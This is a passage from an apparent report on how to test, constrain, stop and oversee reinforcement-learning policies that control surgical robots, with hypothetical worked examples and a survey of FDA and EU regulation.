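Researchers could run statistical verification on a surgical simulator today, because the method requires only a large number of runs. For the result to apply to patients, the random scenarios would have to reflect how anatomy, tissue stiffness and breathing vary between people. The simulator would also have to register the harm in question, such as a tear, and researchers would have to compare the simulated forces with measurements on real tissue.

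Experts want more realistic tests. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), 22 specialists voted over three rounds on how to test clot-removal robots, with consensus set at 80% agreement. Of those who gave an opinion, 89% considered deformable vessels important in simulations, 86% pulsation and 82% blood flow. The guidewire simulations described earlier had rigid vessel walls and no blood.

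Reachability verification would need guaranteed limits on the movement and force resulting from every possible action, which a better simulator alone would not provide. The wheeled robot moves predictably and its obstacles keep their shape, but tissue yields when an instrument pushes it, and its response can depend on earlier pushes.

The check would also need a realistic limit on measurement error. Software that located the guidewire's tip in patients' X-ray videos made errors of several millimetres. If the limit had to cover errors that large, the check would probably find no safe action.

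### The minimum a study should report

The thrombectomy panel agreed on common metrics for simulations, phantoms and cadavers. All voters supported success rate. At least 80% also supported procedure time, handling errors, failures such as entering the wrong branch, and the mean and maximum forces at the instrument's tip, at its base and on the vessel wall. Fewer than 80% supported counting how many times the tip touches the wall, which is reasonable because the instrument normally slides along it.

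However, the position statement advises early research to focus on success, errors, path length and time. It leaves force for later because nobody has established how much force is excessive or how forces in a phantom relate to injuries in patients. That is reasonable for phantoms, where measuring force can require extra sensors. But a simulator already calculates force, and if researchers published the peak force of every run, others could apply a limit once one exists.

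Basic information is often missing in robotics generally. *Physical AI* cites an assessment that found inadequate reporting of trial counts, starting conditions and types of failure. A study that makes a claim about hard constraints should report at least:

- each constraint with its unit, its limit, the evidence for that limit and how often the system recorded the quantity
- the number of policies trained and how the researchers chose the one they tested
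- the number of patients or phantoms, how many of them were held out, and the number of runs in each
- the number of runs and the number of patients with at least one violation, each with a 95% upper bound
- the peak force or smallest clearance of every run, including failed, stopped and excluded runs
- the number of interventions by filters and people, and the results with the filter switched off where this is safe to test
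- for any verification, the exact property, the range of inputs and the assumptions about errors and motion

Results should also be separate for easy and difficult anatomy. Suppose that a policy caused violations in two of 61 patients, both with a type II or III aortic arch:

| Aortic arch | Patients | Patients with a violation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 52 | 0 (0%) | 5.6% |
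| Type II or III | 9 | 2 (22%) | 55% |
| All | 61 | 2 (3%) | 10% |

The overall figure of 3% describes neither group well. A hospital could use the separate figures to exclude patients with difficult arches, and the bound of 55% shows how little the researchers know about the violation rate in these patients.

Reports should describe how far each violation exceeded the limit, for how long and where. Spinal surgeons can already grade a breach in steps of 2 mm. For arteries, the panel agreed that tests on living subjects should record perforation, dissection, bleeding in the brain and clot material moving downstream. Researchers can't yet predict these injuries from a force reading, so for now they should publish the force trace around each violation.

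## What must be checked before and during use on a patient

As of December 2026, there seems to be no official procedure for checking a reinforcement learning policy before and during use on a patient. The evidence from the six tasks supports one with eight steps:

1. State each constraint as a quantity with a limit, a unit and a clinical source.
2. Define the anatomies in which the policy may act.
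3. Test the policy separately in easy and difficult anatomies, first in simulation and last in patients.
4. Verify the policy's choices, filter its actions, or do both.
5. Set the readings at which the robot must stop.
6. Define a safe way to stop for each phase of the procedure.
7. Hand control to a clinician who is ready to take it.
8. Record near-violations as well as violations.

### Limits and approved anatomies

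For each limit, developers should state which harm it prevents and what evidence supports the number. Two of the force limits described earlier, 1.5 N for brain arteries and 10 N for ultrasound, have weak support. Until someone measures better values, a cautious developer would choose a much lower limit, for example 0.75 N for a guidewire. Doctors should help choose the limit, because a lower one means more unfinished procedures.

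Developers can define the approved anatomies by features that staff can measure on a scan before the procedure. For a guidewire in the neck, these would include the type of aortic arch and the tortuosity and radius of the arteries. A separate range for each feature isn't enough, because a patient could fall within every range and still have a combination that no test patient had, such as a low first branch with a winding artery.

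The approved range should cover only what the tests covered. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes violations in fewer than 5% of patients with a difficult (type II or III) arch, researchers would need 59 such patients without a violation. Only nine of the 61 patients in the largest guidewire dataset had such an arch, so at that rate researchers would have to collect about 400 scans to find 59. For now, the approved range would have to exclude these patients.

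Stating the range in the instructions may not stop doctors from using the robot outside it, because US law generally lets them use a marketed device for unapproved purposes. The robot's software should therefore compare the patient's measurements with the range, allowing for measurement error, and block an autonomous phase from starting if they fall outside it.

### Testing from simulation to the first patients

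Testers mainly need to know how accurately a robot follows its plan if that plan is fixed, but if the robot chooses its own movements, they also have to test it across the conditions in which it will choose them. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, drew this distinction in a talk described in Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). In his example, researchers tried many variations of a room-clearing task in a digital copy of an operating room, then ran one version of the software on a physical robot in a mock operating room. He also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder removal on a live pig.

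A surgical policy could go through five stages:

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of runs, including rare anatomies | Whether real friction and tissue match the simulator |
| Phantom | Whether the policy and its safeguards work on a physical robot | Injury to living tissue |
| Live animal | Effects of breathing, blood flow and tissue damage | Behaviour in human anatomy |
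| Shadow mode in patients | Which actions the policy proposes in human anatomy | Where those actions would have led |
| Supervised use in patients | Violations and near-violations in approved anatomies | Safety in other anatomies or without a specialist |

In shadow mode, a doctor operates while the policy proposes movements that never reach the robot. This exposes nobody to the policy's mistakes, but the results can be misleading because the doctor's actions, not the policy's, determine which situations the instrument enters. The *EndoRSI* controller, for example, looked sound in replays of recorded data but failed on the physical robot.

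Claims about autonomous surgery don't always make clear what stage of testing the robot has reached. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) states that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) calls SRT-H the clearest medical example, but SRT-H has not operated on a living patient.

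A policy that fails in one anatomical group can still move to the next stage if its approved range excludes that group. Testers should also trigger the robot's stop at the worst moments, such as when the wire is pressing against a bend, because otherwise the first stop under load may happen in a patient.

### When the robot should stop

Verification and filters both depend on assumptions that can fail, so the robot also needs separate stopping conditions. Before each procedure, staff should confirm that the installed software is the version that passed the tests and that the sensors and emergency stop work.

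The force keeps rising until the robot has actually stopped, so the stop has to begin below the limit:

stop threshold = limit − sensor error − *k* × *v* × *t*

Here *k* is how much the force rises per millimetre of further pushing, *v* is the speed of the push and *t* is the time from reaching the threshold to stopping. The table assumes invented values of 0.75 N for the limit, 0.1 N for the sensor error and 0.1 N per mm for *k*. The speed and reaction time in the first row match the top speed and the time between actions in the guidewire simulation.

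| Speed of the push | Reaction time | Further rise in force | Stop threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm/s | 0.135 s | 0.54 N | 0.11 N |
| 10 mm/s | 0.135 s | 0.14 N | 0.51 N |
| 40 mm/s | 0.02 s | 0.08 N | 0.57 N |

A robot that stopped at 0.11 N would rarely reach its target, since even the best simulated policy averaged 0.24 N. Moving more slowly or checking the force more often makes the limit workable. Developers should use the highest *k* they have measured, because the force rises faster at a sharp bend than along a straight stretch.

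Besides stopping because of force, the robot should stop when the tip makes no progress for a set period, since seven of the 18 failed phantom runs in the world-model study ran out of time. It could also stop when it loses sight of the tip or when a filter keeps rejecting the policy's actions. Each additional trigger also causes some unnecessary stops, and stopping carries its own risks.

### Why halting is not always safe

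Freezing a robot in place while it operates in a patient can cause an injury because the body keeps moving and instruments can store force, whereas a factory robot can usually stop safely this way.

If a robot freezes while holding a needle rigidly in the liver, the patient's next breath moves the liver but not the needle, and the needle may tear the tissue around it. Pulling the needle out at once isn't always better, because it may be plugging the hole it made in a vessel.

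A guidewire stuck at a bend behaves like a compressed spring, as in the bench test described earlier. If the robot halts while the wire is compressed, a pulse or a head movement could still release the tip. If the robot was pulling a device when it halted, the device is under tension. It keeps pulling on the artery wall while the motors hold it, and it may recoil if they let go.

Switching off the power can therefore be as dangerous as freezing. A gripper that opens may drop the fat it was holding onto another instrument, or release a vessel that then bleeds. The developer has to choose a stop for each situation:

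| Situation | Danger of freezing | Stop that may be safer |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue held in a gripper | Breathing pulls the tissue against a rigid arm | Keep the grip but let the arm yield to force |
| Endoscope pressing on the bowel wall | The pressure continues | Stop advancing and retreat slowly along the recent path |
| Guidewire stuck at a bend | The stored force can launch the tip | Withdraw slowly until the force drops |
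| Drill in a vertebra | The vertebra moves against the bit | Stop the rotation, then withdraw along the drilled hole |
| Ultrasound probe on the back | A breath raises the contact force | Move away from the skin |
| Needle in a moving organ | The needle tears tissue sideways | Let the arm move with the organ until a clinician decides |

These stops are proposals rather than established practice, and each needs testing. For example, withdrawing a wire can drag on the artery, and an arm that yields may let an instrument drift. The right stop can also change within seconds, so the software must track the phase of the procedure.

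### Handing control to a clinician

A person cannot react fast enough to stop a sudden movement. If a clinician needs one second to react and the wire is advancing at 40 mm/s, it will travel 40 mm in that time, in an artery that may have a radius of 1 mm. To keep that distance to 0.5 mm, the robot would have to advance at 0.5 mm/s, and a 150 mm route would take five minutes. The robot therefore has to stop automatically before the clinician takes over.

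In the presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) warns that an autonomous device may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it. Agler adds that users who interact less with a device can lose awareness of its state or the patient's, which makes them less able to intervene.

The display should show the clinician the instrument's position, the current force and the reason for the stop. The robot should keep the instrument safe until the clinician confirms the takeover. If the clinician's hand controller and the instrument are in different positions, the software must match them before the clinician takes control, or the instrument could jump.

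The clinician also has to be able to finish the procedure by hand. *The digital scalpel* compares AI in surgery to autopilots, which made flying safer but eroded pilots' manual skill and awareness. If a hospital gives all its easy cases to a robot, its doctors are left with only the difficult ones and get less practice for them. The hospital would need to reserve some ordinary cases for manual work or train staff on simulators.

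### What near-violations can reveal

A near-violation occurs when the robot comes close to a limit without crossing it, for example by exceeding 80% of the maximum force. Suppose a hospital carries out 200 procedures without a violation, but near-violations rise from two in the first 100 procedures to 11 in the next 100. Although the violation rate stays at zero, the increase in near-violations suggests that something has changed, such as the patients, the instruments or the calibration of a sensor.

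During every procedure, the robot should record the highest force, the smallest clearance, and each filter correction, stop and takeover. Someone outside the development team should review these records, and the hospital should decide in advance which findings will lead it to suspend the policy's use.

The records would also matter after an injury. Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* raises the question of whether the surgeon, hospital, developer or manufacturer should be liable, and what evidence, such as audit logs or expectations about human override, should decide it.

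### A patient outside the tested range

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's robot is permitted to steer a guidewire through the aorta and into the common carotid arteries of patients with a type I aortic arch and a tortuosity of up to 1.3. In tests of its policy on 60 such patients, the force never exceeded 0.75 N. The scan of a new stroke patient shows a type III arch and a tortuosity of 1.4.

The 0.75 N limit still applies, but the tests provide no evidence that the policy will stay within it in these arteries. The software prevents the autonomous phase from starting in the arch. Adding a filter wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has tested the filter's model of the wire in such an arch either.

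The descending aorta is fairly straight. If the policy has separate approval for that part of the route and the patient's measurements fit, it can steer the wire to a fixed point below the arch and stop there. A specialist then takes over, probably with a differently shaped catheter. If the hospital has no specialist, staff must arrange a remote operator or a transfer before inserting the wire, because otherwise nobody will be able to continue when the robot stops. The hospital also records the refusal so it knows how many patients the approved range leaves out.

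Now suppose the software misreads the scan and classifies the arch as type I. The policy starts, and the wire catches at the entrance to the left carotid artery. At 10 mm/s, the robot begins to stop at 0.51 N (second row of the earlier table), so the force should peak at no more than 0.75 N. The robot withdraws the wire slowly until the force drops, and the specialist takes over. The patient is probably unharmed, but the record should still list a failed screening check. If the hospital logged only injuries, the same mistake could recur in the next patient.

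This outcome depends on a force sensor. The guidewire systems tested in phantoms worked without force readings, so they could not have stopped in this way.

### Whether a surgeon will notice a wrong action

Developers often rely on a supervising surgeon to catch errors. In a 2026 experiment in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested whether surgeons reject wrong AI advice. Nineteen surgeons judged mock-ups of AI-suggested incisions, drawn onto 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

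The surgeons were only 16 percentage points more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one. They also rejected almost a quarter of the correct suggestions, so they did not simply approve everything. If the 71 decisions were independent, the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions could plausibly be between 49% and 71%. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the same 19 people made all the decisions.

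If the reported overall accuracy of 65.4% counts every acceptance and rejection, about 160 suggestions were correct and almost a third were wrong. A robot ready for patients would make mistakes far less often, and a surgeon who has watched hundreds of good runs may be less alert to a bad one.

The 60.6% figure doesn't transfer directly to a moving robot. A surgeon watching a robot can see the instrument approach the tissue and may notice an unusual movement before contact, which a still frame can't show. But an autonomous robot continues unless someone intervenes, so the surgeon has to notice the error and react in time, whereas a suggested incision does nothing until the surgeon acts on it. The detection rate on a real robot could be higher or lower, so developers would have to measure it.

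Radiologists made similar mistakes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
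| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. This study also used still images and simulated advice, so it supports the general finding but doesn't settle whether it applies to robots. A white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation in the same way.

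Supervision is still worth having, but developers should credit it only with the protection they have measured. If a policy would cause a violation in one of 1,000 procedures and supervisors stopped 39% of these in time, the rate would fall only to about one in 1,650. Researchers could measure the real share by inserting faulty movements into phantom runs without warning the surgeon, then recording how many the surgeon stopped and how quickly.

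### International standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though regulators rely on them heavily. ISO 14971 is the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers who follow it identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and keep checking them once the device is in use. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

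It does rank the ways to reduce risk, with a safer design first, then protective measures, and then warnings and training. For a surgical robot, a speed cap would come before a filter, and a filter before telling the surgeon to watch closely. The experiments on human supervision support that order.

IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotic surgical equipment. It applies to the whole robot, and meeting it doesn't prove that a learned policy will choose safe actions.

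IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy, contains guidance and no requirements. Manufacturers can use it to describe which parts of a task the machine performs: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. While a working group was drafting a report on the subject, *Unofficial comments on FDA's RASD discussion paper* (2015) noted that the draft placed remote-controlled systems at the lower levels of autonomy. A policy that selects and carries out its own movements would be at a higher level, but the level doesn't determine how much evidence the policy needs.

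### US device review

In the US, a company needs FDA authorisation to sell a surgical robot, and a study of a risky unapproved device on patients needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board. Most surgical robots are in Class II, for moderate risk, so their makers usually have to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Agler warns that adding autonomy can move a device into the stricter process for high-risk devices, where the maker has to show safety and effectiveness directly.

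The FDA has already authorised some narrow autonomous functions. Agler's examples include the Maestro system, which uses machine learning to track surgical instruments and automatically moves the camera to keep a chosen one in view. Aiming the camera badly can disrupt an operation but does not put pressure on an artery.

Retraining a policy changes the device. SAGES points out in a paper on regulation that the device classes were designed for products with fixed functions. US law now allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future software changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes within it without a new submission. Retraining a guidewire policy on more type I arches might fit such a plan, but extending it to type III arches could need a new review. The FDA's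 guidance on writing these plans is not binding.

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots. The 50-page draft covers matters such as delays, control of instrument motion, software and clinical data (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots (Medmarc, 2026, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*), although the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to address questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The FDA has made surgical robots a priority for guidance in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

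In August, the FDA also asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate medical devices with generative AI, including how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the paper. The FDA's paper creates no obligations, but it could matter for robots controlled by vision-language models, such as the bile-duct endoscope.

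### The FDA workshop of December 2026

The FDA held a workshop on robotic devices with autonomous or remotely operated functions on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its purpose, according to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), was to learn from manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and others how to weigh the benefits and risks. Medmarc notes that the agenda included terminology, technical questions and future policy.

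RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that "developments in multiple fields" have accelerated their autonomous capabilities. The workshop did not change what manufacturers must do. Terminology was still on the agenda, which suggests that detailed rules for autonomous surgery are some way off.

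### EU device and AI law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation now requires manufacturers to manage risks, provide clinical evidence, reduce the danger from single faults and report serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions that might have led to death or serious injury, so the law already covers some near-violations.

The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, which will include a policy that controls a surgical robot. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), the amendment postpones the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028.

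From that date, the AI Act will require automatic logging and effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to halt it "in a safe state", and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act does not define a safe state for a needle in a liver or a wire in an artery.

Robots already on the market by then may be exempt from these requirements until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies this grace period. Whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change could become important.

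Medical devices remain subject to both laws, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes the lack of a separate approach for them as a main outcome of the negotiations. This could still change, because the European Commission proposed revising device law in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. In mid-2026, the Council of the EU reported that the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027.

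### Steps that no rule yet requires

The table's middle column lists the closest binding rules. The right-hand column lists parts of the eight-step procedure that these rules don't spell out, though a regulator could ask for them when reviewing a particular device.

| Step | Closest binding rule | What no rule yet requires |
|---|---|---|
| State limits | Risk management (EU and US) | A measured injury threshold for each tissue |
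| Define anatomies | Intended use (EU and US) | Software that refuses patients outside the tested range |
| Test by difficulty | Evidence of safety and performance (EU and US) | Separate violation rates for difficult anatomy |
| Verify or filter | Software validation (EU and US) | A proof or a safety filter for a learned policy |
| Set stop conditions | Protection against single faults (EU) | Thresholds that allow for delay and sensor error |
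| Stop safely | Halt in a safe state (EU, from August 2028) | A tested stop for each phase |
| Hand over control | Human oversight (EU, from August 2028) | Measured takeover times and detection rates |
| Record near-violations | Reports of potentially harmful malfunctions (EU and US) | The smallest safety margin of every procedure |

The two most important gaps probably concern the range of cases tested and whether the robot can stop safely. A developer can meet a general duty to manage risk and still test only easy anatomies, or install an emergency stop that freezes the robot when holding still is unsafe.

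### How much proof to demand

The argument for strict proof starts with the number of patients a policy could affect. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. At that volume, a policy that injured one patient in 10,000 would injure about 310 people a year. All copies of a policy also share its weaknesses, so one error could harm similar patients in many hospitals before anyone noticed the pattern.

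The argument against delay is that most eligible patients now go without a thrombectomy. In the UK figures given earlier, 150 of every 1,000 people admitted with a stroke are eligible and 44 receive one, which leaves 106 without. Suppose the treatment would spare one in five of them a serious disability. A robot that succeeded in 58% of cases, the world model's success rate in new simulated anatomies, would spare about 12 people. If it perforated an artery in 2% of patients, twice the rate in the trial with doctors, it would injure about two. On these figures, waiting for a robot as safe as a specialist would do more harm than using this one.

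The calculation assumes that a hospital without a specialist lacks only the ability to steer. Someone still has to open the artery, remove the clot and treat any perforation, and the policies described earlier do none of this. Such a hospital also has nobody on site who can take over when the robot stops. The patients with the most to gain from autonomy would therefore be treated where those three tasks are hardest to carry out.

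Remote surgery could help with both problems. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, describes companies preparing for surgeons to operate from hundreds of miles away. A remote specialist could steer the difficult stretches and take over after a stop, though the connection would be a new point of failure. If remote operation works well, there is also less reason to accept a less proven policy, because these patients would have another option. Meanwhile, Medmarc reports that the US health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to projects that include autonomous robots for treating strokes.

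The standard of proof should depend on what the patient would otherwise receive. If a specialist is available, the policy should match the specialist's complication rate in the same kind of anatomy. If the alternative is no treatment, a higher risk can be justified, but only with a working stop mechanism, a remote clinician who can take over, and a public record of results. Patients at hospitals with specialists need the robot least, but those hospitals are the safer place to gather the first evidence.
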